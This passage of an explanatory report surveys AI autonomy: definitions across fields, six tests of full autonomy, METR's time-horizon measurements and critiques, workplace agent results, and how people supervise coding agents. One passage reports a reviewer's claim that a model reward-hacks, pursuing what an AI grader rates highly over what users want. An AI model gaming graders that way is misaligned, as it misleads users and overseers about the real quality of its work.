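# Dimensions of Autonomy in Current AI Systems, Compared with Full Autonomy

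## What autonomy means and what full autonomy would require

The autonomy of an AI system is the extent to which it acts, keeps running and directs itself without people or other systems doing part of the work. Roboticists, biologists, philosophers and software engineers do not all use the word for the same property. A system can have one kind of autonomy without another, such as when it completes long tasks alone but people pay for its electricity, or when it draws energy from its surroundings but follows a fixed program.

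Many of the systems that people now describe as autonomous are AI agents. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. On its own, it only takes an input, such as text or images, and computes an output. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can take a series of actions toward a goal. For example, it can run a command, read the result and pick the next command. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that there is no agreed definition of an agent. It defined one as an AI system with tools for actions such as running code, calling outside software services and sending messages to other agents. Older writing uses "agent" for anything that acts, including robots, animals and people.

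A coding agent, an AI agent that writes and tests software, can work for hours with nobody at the keyboard, and by February 2026 Anthropic had described groups of agents that did so. But if the company that hosts it cuts the power, it stops until someone restores the supply. By contrast, EcoBot-II, a small robot from the mid-2000s, runs on dead flies, which bacteria in its fuel cells digest to release electrons. It creeps toward light for two or three seconds about every 14 minutes, reports the temperature, and otherwise sits idle while it builds up charge.

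Either the coding agent or the robot could reasonably be called the more autonomous. The coding agent chooses from an enormous range of actions but runs entirely on power that other people supply, whereas the robot chooses almost nothing but generates its own electricity on board. The case for the robot is weakened by the fact that its makers put the flies in by hand, one to each fuel cell. In *Artificial symbiosis*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues claimed only "some partial form" of energetic autonomy for it. Comparing the two further requires separating several things that the word "autonomy" covers.

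### Self-rule, and what each field made of it

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and began as a political term. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), a Greek city-state had autonomy if it could enact its own laws and manage its own affairs independently of any foreign power. People began to apply the word widely to persons only during the Enlightenment, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*.

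Philosophers have mostly discussed autonomy in people, asking whose rules a person lives by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* separates moral autonomy, which for Kant is the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself, from personal autonomy, which concerns how people run their lives more generally. Both are demanding standards. The University of Queensland's *Autonomy*, written by legal scholars, notes that a hospital patient who is under duress or has impaired thinking may not meet them.

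Engineers require much less of an autonomous system. Governing a machine has long meant controlling it, as a steam engine's governor controls its speed, so a self-governing machine came to mean one that controls its own operation. The University of Queensland scholars define an autonomous system, in the engineering sense, as one that can sense its environment and act in it in pursuit of goals, without real-time interaction with a human operator. Designers and operators still choose the goals. Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals under uncertainty, by whatever means. Bekey, in *Autonomous Robots*, includes the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example because it does its job without explicit human control.

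Biologists instead looked at how an organism keeps itself alive. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, whose work began this tradition in the 1970s, defined autonomy as "the condition of subordinating all changes to the maintenance of the organization". A bacterium meets this definition, but a Roomba does not, because cleaning floors doesn't maintain the robot's own organization.

The three fields have therefore kept different parts of self-rule: the choice of rules, the control of behaviour, and the upkeep of the thing that behaves. Researchers have since divided autonomy further, and Vernon and Vincze (2017) note in *Cognition-Autonomy Framework* that the literature distinguishes more than twenty types. Two pairs of terms describe most of the differences between the coding agent and the robot.

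### Computational and energy autonomy

In *Energetically Autonomous Robots* (2004), Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman, the team behind EcoBot, complained that roboticists had treated autonomy almost entirely as a matter of computation. They adopted a distinction from McFarland and Spier's 1997 work on self-sufficient robots. Computational autonomy is the ability to decide on actions and carry them out independently, whether or not those actions have anything to do with getting energy. Energetic autonomy is the ability of an agent to keep itself in a viable state for long periods. Its behaviour must never lead to an "irrecoverable debt in any vital resource", meaning that it must not cross a lethal limit.

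Their example is a battery-powered robot. People release it to carry out a task, and nobody intervenes while it works. When it finishes or its charge runs low, it returns to a base for recharging, new instructions or both. Its decisions and its control of its own movements count as autonomous. But the authors argue that it could not recharge and complete the task without a human in the loop.

Even a charging base that works automatically depends on people to install it and keep it connected to the grid, though no one has to attend to each recharge. The example therefore holds when the whole power supply is considered, not just the moment of plugging in.

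The authors' definition of energetic autonomy covers more than energy supply, since a worn-out motor could take a robot past a lethal limit just as an empty battery could. Their own work, however, concerns fuel. This report uses "energy autonomy" for the narrower ability to stay supplied with energy over long periods without human help, and treats repair separately.

The word "computational" can mislead when applied to software. A coding agent has a great deal of computational autonomy but usually owns no computer. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks used "autonomy" for robots without a tether, which carried both their energy supply and their computing hardware on board. An AI agent whose model runs in someone else's data centre has neither its own energy supply nor its own computing hardware. The missing property might be called compute independence, which means running on hardware that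 the system carries or controls and that others cannot withdraw.

The coding agent has far more computational autonomy than EcoBot-II. EcoBot-II has somewhat more energy autonomy, mostly because it can convert raw food into electricity, although it cannot find the food.

### Ability and permission

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) starts from two everyday senses of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is an entity's capability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. Neither implies the other, so a machine may have abilities that people don't let it use.

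NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than they were allowed to. Failure would have been very costly, so a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. The opposite mistake is to let a machine act freely in a situation it cannot handle. This is called over-trust. The freedom from approval and supervision that people actually grant a system can be called its latitude, and people may change it overnight without changing the machine.

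"Self-sufficiency" has several meanings. Bradshaw and colleagues mostly use it for competence at a task in a given situation, and Vernon and Vincze equate it with the ability to deal with unpredictable tasks and surroundings. In everyday use, it can also mean supplying one's own needs, such as by growing food. A rover may be very good at navigating around rocks but unable to replace a wheel, so it seems better to test competence, supply and maintenance separately.

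### Behavioural and constitutive autonomy

The second pair of terms comes from artificial life, the field that builds or simulates lifelike systems. In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) reviewed how researchers in the field used the word "autonomy" and found no common definition. They sorted the uses by whether researchers looked at a system's outward behaviour or its internal organisation.

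Behavioural autonomy is judged by whether a system interacts stably or flexibly with its environment, regardless of who built or maintains it. A system can have it even if a designer decided everything about what the system is and where its boundaries lie.

A system has constitutive autonomy if its own activity produces and maintains it. A living cell makes the membrane and enzymes that keep it going, and biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. A robot does not produce or maintain itself in this way. It can be switched off for a year and remain the same robot, whereas an animal soon breaks down once its metabolism stops. Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe wrote in 1974 that such machines are "by constitution non-autonomous", because their operation plays no part in creating or maintaining them.

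Froese and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of criteria have drawbacks. Behavioural criteria are easy to meet. In the loosest usage they cite, even a remotely controlled Mars explorer counts as an autonomous agent, and one author they quote groups thermostats with human beings because both face the question of what to do next. Constitutive criteria are more exact, but they exclude all the robots of the time and most if not all other artificial agents. Froese and colleagues therefore propose keeping both, as two dimensions of autonomy.

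They then consider whether autonomy comes in degrees. Behavioural autonomy plainly does, although nobody had settled how to measure them. Constitutive autonomy does not on Varela's strict account, because a system either produces itself or doesn't. Other researchers disagree. Mark Bickhard, for example, counts the active contributions a system makes to its own persistence, and a system can make more or fewer of these. The graded account is more useful for comparing machines, because every current robot scores zero on the strict one.

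The two pairs of terms classify systems differently. A later EcoBot that caught its own flies and never ran short would have energy autonomy, but it would not be constitutively autonomous, because its chassis and motors would still have been made in a workshop. The bacteria inside EcoBot-II do produce and maintain themselves, so the robot has constitutively autonomous parts without being constitutively autonomous itself. In 2007, Froese and colleagues concluded that artificial agents had become more behaviourally autonomous since the early 1990s, but that most research was not even addressing the problem of constitutive autonomy.

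### Six tests

These distinctions, together with the older question of who chooses the goals, suggest full autonomy as an ideal against which to compare real systems. A fully autonomous system would need no outside agent to act, stay supplied, maintain itself, learn or set its goals. This definition leads to six tests.

1. The system acts without help. It completes its tasks without a person filling in for abilities that it lacks. Difficulty matters here: Vernon and Vincze distinguish tasks that someone has specified completely in advance from tasks where the objects, their positions and the best method are all uncertain.
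2. It runs unsupervised. Nobody approves its steps, watches it or stands ready to take over. The Mars rovers failed this test while having more ability than their operators used.
3. It keeps itself supplied. For a robot this mainly means energy. A software agent needs electricity too, and also the computers that it runs on.
4. It maintains itself. It detects faults, works out their cause and corrects them, in its hardware as well as its software. At the far end of this test lies constitutive autonomy, where the system also produces its own parts.
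5. It learns from its own experience. When it meets a situation like one it has met before, it changes its response according to what worked, and so gets better over time without anyone retraining it.
6. It sets its own goals. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, contrasts "executive" autonomy, which concerns carrying out a given goal, with goal autonomy, where the agent has goals of its own. Goal autonomy is the ability to form or revise one's own goals and not only to choose means to given ones.

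A system can do well on one test while failing another by design. In 2001 Paul Horn, a vice-president of IBM, introduced the term "autonomic computing" for computer systems that manage themselves. Such a system would configure, protect and heal itself, which would go some way toward passing the fourth test. But it would pursue high-level objectives set by human administrators, so it would fail the sixth.

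The tests also need a stated scope. Bradshaw and colleagues observe that no entity, including a person, is competent in every task and situation, while even a very simple machine looks autonomous if its task is narrow enough. A home thermostat acts without help in a living room but would not work as an outdoor sensor in an Antarctic winter. "Acts without help" therefore means little without a stated task and conditions, as does "keeps itself supplied" without a stated length of time.

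The list leaves out reproduction because autonomy does not seem to require it. A mule cannot breed, but it is no less autonomous than a horse. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman included reproduction in his notion of an autonomous agent, while Ieropoulos and colleagues deliberately left it out of theirs.

### Why full autonomy is not isolation

A system can pass the third and fourth tests and still need things from outside, as every organism does. Animals need food and air, plants need light and water, and both give off waste.

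The EcoBot laboratory encountered this point in its fuel cells. In a closed cell, which exchanges no fluids, a person has to feed the bacteria by hand, and acid waste builds up. In an open cell, a steady flow of fresh liquid brings in food. Ieropoulos and colleagues remark that living organisms work in the open way, which they consider far better.

The kind of dependence is therefore what matters. Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguished two kinds in 1995, according to the blog post *Bounded autonomy* (2007). An agent has a resource dependence when it needs a resource for an action that serves one of its goals, and a social dependence when it needs another agent to do something. For example, a wild plant has a resource dependence on rain, while a houseplant has a social dependence on the person who waters it, who may forget or be away.

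Full autonomy allows a system to depend on its natural surroundings, but not on someone else's continuing decision to supply what it needs. A solar-powered robot that needs sunshine could still pass the third test, while a coding agent that relies on a company to keep providing electricity and computers does not. The agent would still fail if it earned money and paid the bill itself, because the seller would still have to act. The agent and the seller would then depend on each other, which would put the agent in a stronger position than relying on charity but would not make it independent.

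Some cases are borderline. A fly-catching robot needs flies, which are agents in the broad sense. But it does not need them to do anything on its behalf, so it makes more sense to treat them as a resource. Dependence on sunlight can become social if somebody owns the field and may fence it off.

It therefore helps to ask from whom, and for what, a system is autonomous. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) treat autonomy as a relation in which an agent is autonomous from its environment, or from other agents, with respect to a given resource and a given goal. The same agent may depend on them for a different goal. They argue that belonging to an organisation limits what an agent may do, but can also give it powers it would otherwise lack and so even increase its autonomy.

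By this standard, no human being is fully autonomous. Bradshaw and colleagues quote a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, as saying that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers. They point out that even a Navy SEAL, who seems highly independent, relies heavily on his team, and the team relies on the rest of the Navy. They also think researchers have wasted effort by treating complete independence as the ultimate goal, since skilled people have played crucial roles in the hardest deployments, such as planetary rovers and disaster robots.

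That is a good objection to making full autonomy a design goal, but a weaker objection to using it as a standard for comparison, because measuring how far a system is from full autonomy does not commit anyone to building a fully autonomous one.

### The narrower engineering usage

Engineers often use "full autonomy" to mean passing only the second test. Vernon and Vincze describe a scale that runs from fully manual operation, where a person controls the robot remotely, to fully automatic operation, where the robot works without help or intervention from an operator. A fully automatic robot may still rely on people for fuel, spare parts and its purpose.

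Aircraft show how much this usage leaves out. The University of Queensland scholars suggest that people might agree to call an aircraft autonomous if it can taxi, take off, navigate and land by itself, even though humans would still load, refuel and maintain it. The scholars also describe judging such a machine's autonomy by how seldom the pilot has to step in and by how general the pilot's instructions can be. An aircraft that needs only to be told to fly from Melbourne to Brisbane has more autonomy than one that needs coordinates, altitudes and air speeds. Neither measure considers who refuels the aircraft or who decided it should go to Brisbane.

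## Completing tasks without human help

The first test of full autonomy is whether a system completes its tasks without help. By late 2026, the best AI agents often do this on software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They also fail at many shorter, ordinary office and research tasks. Most disagreement about these agents' capabilities is over which of these two facts matters more.

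### The working loop

A program called a scaffold turns an AI model's outputs into actions. It first sends the model the task, a list of available tools and a description of the current situation, such as the names of the files in a folder. The model then outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to produce its next request. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a final answer or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

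Suppose an agent has to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. It might search the code for the payment routine, read it, and guess that the program sends a second request when the bank is slow to reply. It then writes a test that imitates a slow bank. If the test produces only one charge, the guess was wrong, and that result becomes part of the input from which the model chooses its next step. If the test produces two charges, the agent changes the code and reruns the test, stopping once the second charge is gone. The loop needs no separate mechanism for correcting mistakes, because the results of each action go back to the model, and a good enough model responds to them.

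Current models can work without help for a long time after a single instruction. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, turned a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. There seemed to be no public instructions for doing this, so the agent studied the code of the keyboard's two control apps to learn how to change the keys' colours and detect movements of the knob and joystick. It then wrote six games. It needed no help and got the console working on the first try.

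Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic tried a much larger task with the same model. An engineer asked it to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. Over eight days it coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, agents that each took on part of the job. The system boots on a laptop and has its own disk and network drivers, windows, an installer and a login screen. Demonstrations like these show that an agent can complete such a task at least once, but not how often it fails.

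### Why long tasks fail

The simplest reason agents fail more often on longer tasks is that errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the task, it will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. An agent that errs in 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten errors before they do any harm also finishes about 90% of the time. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

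Agents also lose context. A model's record of the task is its input, which has a maximum length. On a long job, the accumulated commands, results and files exceed that length, so the scaffold has to drop or summarise the older parts, or the agent has to keep notes in files and reread them. A summary can omit a condition that the user mentioned once at the start, and the agent may then violate it without triggering an error message.

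Some of the context an agent needs was never in its input. The agent has to discover or guess things that an employee of three years would know, such as which colleague to ask, which parts of the code are fragile and what the boss disliked about the last report.

A third problem arises when nobody has clearly defined success. In the online shop, the test gives the agent a definite sign that it can stop, but a research plan or a marketing strategy has no such test. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that people in real workplaces are sometimes unsure what needs doing, change their goals during a project, and disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

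An agent working without human help may stop too early, or it may satisfy a measurable substitute for what the user wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi criticizes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for reward hacking. He thinks the model can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. This is one reviewer's judgment, though he says most feedback on the model has also been negative.

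### How METR measures the length of tasks

The time horizon, METR's best-known measure of these abilities, is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. METR researchers proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because high scores on AI tests had become hard to translate into real-world terms. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which starts with measuring how long people take to do the tasks.

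METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

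To test an agent, METR connects the model to a scaffold and adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger set, for about 1,000 runs in total. A program scores the results, and people review any run that looks like reward hacking.

METR then fits a curve to the results. For each model, it uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and never leaves the range from 0 to 1, to predict the chance of success from the human time. The equation can be written as

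p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where p is the probability of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. Because the equation uses logarithms to base 2, what matters is how many doublings separate the task from the horizon.

For an illustrative model with h = 16 hours and b = 0.6, a two-hour task is three doublings below h, so the exponent is −0.6 × 3 = −1.8 and p is about 0.86. The 80% horizon is the task length t at which p = 0.8. At that length, b(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, so t is about 2.3 doublings below 16 hours, or about 3.2 hours.

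| Time a human needs | Chance of success in the illustrative model |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 95% |
| 2 hours | 86% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

For 99% reliability, the same model would have to stick to tasks of about five minutes. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus therefore objects that 50% is a low bar and that a graph based on that level does not measure reliable performance at all. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

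Marcus's objection matters less when the agent's work is easy to check. A user who can test the result in a minute may be happy with an agent that succeeds half the time, but one who wants to leave it alone with the company accounts needs the higher success rate, which nobody has measured.

Retrying a failed task helps only some of the time. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. Independent slips therefore explain only some of the failures, since many came from particular tasks that the agent could not do at all.

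The time horizon measures the length of tasks an agent can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. METR says it is not the length of time an agent can work, though people often read it that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and how long people let them run depends on trust as well as ability. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

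### From minutes to hours

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. In the version of the test that METR introduced in early 2026, GPT-5 reached 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, reached 320 minutes. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours, though METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

METR's estimates became less certain as time horizons grew. Lee points out that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of both shorter and longer tasks, and it was running out of tasks that the models failed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest.

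The estimated speed of growth depends on the years and tasks included. METR originally estimated that the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. With the new tasks, the estimated doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The new tasks also changed the estimates for individual models, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

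*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside check of the statistics, accounted for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, presumably because a task that defeats some professionals is longer than the successful times suggest. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

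If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are. This bias could also affect the growth rate, and the public data are not enough to test for it.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian reanalysed 26 models on 228 tasks without this assumption and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose with human time between about 2 and 30 minutes. Elsewhere, METR's assumption held fairly well. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 probably came from models passing through this range, but that doesn't help to explain growth from five hours to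 16.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research and development. The full title adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The design addresses the two main complaints about the old test. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and tasks that are more open-ended.

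Some abilities were still improving exponentially. According to the article, the earlier rate was one doubling every four months, close to METR's figure of 131 days. But the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

In one of the new tasks, models had to design an AI evaluation. METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. However, METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The higher rating is a little hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can be barely competent and still not help the people who asked for it. In another new task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

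A likely cause is the way companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a compatible result from other data. It found that improvement had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that there may not have been the same speed-up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

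METR doubts that anyone will soon have a firm trend for AI performance on judgment tasks, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Experts have to read and grade the answers to each judgment task, so there will probably never be as many judgment tasks as coding tasks.

METR had already tried another alternative to pass-or-fail scoring. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a contest in which volunteers train a small language model as fast as possible. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people spent about $2,500 worth of labour for every 1% of extra speed, and most of their time went into ideas that didn't work.

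Six AI models started from an already highly optimised version and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did best, speeding up the training by about 1% and 1.5% respectively. Agents were better value than people only below their expenditure horizons, so they again did worst where the work was extensive. Several stronger models have appeared since.

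### Results from real work

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still fall short of an ordinary professional standard. Epoch is one small employer whose work is largely research and writing, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of work, such as bookkeeping.

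OpenAI has much more data, from agents that its researchers use every day. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These are large gains for seven months, but agents working alone still failed at more than half of the tasks in each group.

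Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, the long computations in which a new model learns from data, but at only 35% of attempts to launch them and 25% of attempts to write the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates from the same assessment: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

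Agents did far better on communication than on serving code, even though programmers can at least partly test serving code automatically and nobody can do that for most communication. This does not fit neatly with the idea that agents do best where a computer can check the answer. Perhaps serving code demands more knowledge of a large private system, or a single mistake in it does more damage.

TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. An agent that stops and reports that it failed makes less work for its user than one that returns a plausible but faulty result.

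### Do benchmark horizons overstate real ability?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks AI models can complete. He uses the 80% horizon, which is the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. Based on data from inside the companies, this is around nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. The benchmark-based estimates are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer.

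Naam derives those longer figures from scores on Epoch's index, using a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. METR did not measure them directly, so some of the gap could come from the rule and not from METR's tasks.

Another part of the gap comes from whose time is counted. METR times people who are new to the project, like a recent hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code may do the same job much faster, so a company that times its own experts will record a shorter time for the same task. Naam estimates this difference at up to tenfold. If the full tenfold difference applied here, only a three- or fourfold gap would be left to explain.

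METR's own checks support much of the rest of Witkin's criticism. Its original paper found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and follow-up work found that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. METR also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's published list of ways its test tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalize a single mistake.

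Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance seems too strong. How long a task takes humans does predict whether a model will fail it, and METR's ranking of the models broadly agrees with other tests. But the criticism does rule out reading a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do any two days of a professional's work.

Naam also claims that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. But METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, though from very different starting levels.

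OpenAI's figures suggest how real progress could look fast by one measure and slow by another. Fitting METR's equation to the two completion rates for each month, and treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough calculation, because two points are very few for fitting a curve and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. If it is roughly right, agents at OpenAI became much more likely to succeed at long tasks but remained almost as likely to fail at short ones.

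The slow growth at 80% may have a less discouraging explanation. Researchers probably hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hold down the success rate even if the agents were getting better at every task. A fixed benchmark avoids this problem because it gives every model the same tasks. Settling the question would require testing each new model on the same set of real tasks, with all their mess and missing context.

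## How much human supervision remains in use

An AI agent that could finish a day's work alone may still stop every minute because its user wants to approve each command. It would fail the second test of full autonomy, running unsupervised, because it lacks latitude rather than ability. Researchers can learn little about latitude from tests of ability, so they have to study records of how people use these systems.

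During 2026, people began approving fewer of their coding agents' actions themselves, partly because Anthropic assigned the approval to another program. Robotaxis carry passengers without a human driver, but their operators keep remote staff on duty to respond to the cars' requests for help.

### Forms of supervision

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide what an agent may do. They cite earlier research that separates four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning together, monitoring the work live and reviewing it afterwards. The owner of the online shop that charges some customers twice could use all four by barring the agent from the customer database, agreeing a plan with it, watching its commands as they run and reading the changed code at the end.

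She could also make the agent wait for her approval before each action. This can prevent harm, but only if she is present and pays attention. If she watches and interrupts when something looks wrong, the agent can keep working, though she has to notice the problem in time. Reviewing the result afterwards takes the least attention, but it comes too late to stop the agent from deleting a database. It may also miss some of what the agent did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that some actions, such as reading a file of passwords, leave no trace in the finished code.

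An agent can also stop and ask the user a question. The user then doesn't have to watch it work, but the agent has to recognise when it needs help.

Salerno and colleagues found that how closely people check an agent depends on how much they trust it, how important the task is, how rushed they are and what an action could damage. The same person may therefore check the same agent more closely on one task than on another.

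### Anthropic's study of February 2026

Anthropic's study that defined an agent by its tools also measured how much latitude people gave Claude. It used two datasets. One included about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Anthropic could follow from start to finish. The other was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single requests to use a tool) made through Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies build Claude into their own software. The API sample covered thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link the separate calls into whole jobs. To protect privacy, Anthropic had Claude classify the records instead of having people read them.

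Anthropic first measured turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggested that it fell because the group of users became larger and more varied, with the number of users doubling between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

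Experienced users more often used full auto-approval, which lets the AI take every action without waiting for consent. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. This seems plausible, but the pattern could have other causes. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from users discovering that they could change this setting. The data covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025,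 so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user and may have been more trusting from the start.

Claude also limited its own autonomy by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) and to request missing passwords or other access (12%). These last two reasons account for a third of stops and seem to reflect gaps in what the agent could reach or do alone more than caution.

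In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a human in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. When its staff checked the classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes identified a human where there was none. This could happen when an agent was moderating messages that people had written to somebody else. The estimates could also be too low, because a customer's employees may review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see them. The 73% is a share of actions, and long jobs count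 for more in the sample because they involve many calls. The share of agents with a human supervisor could therefore be quite different.

### The deployment overhang and running time

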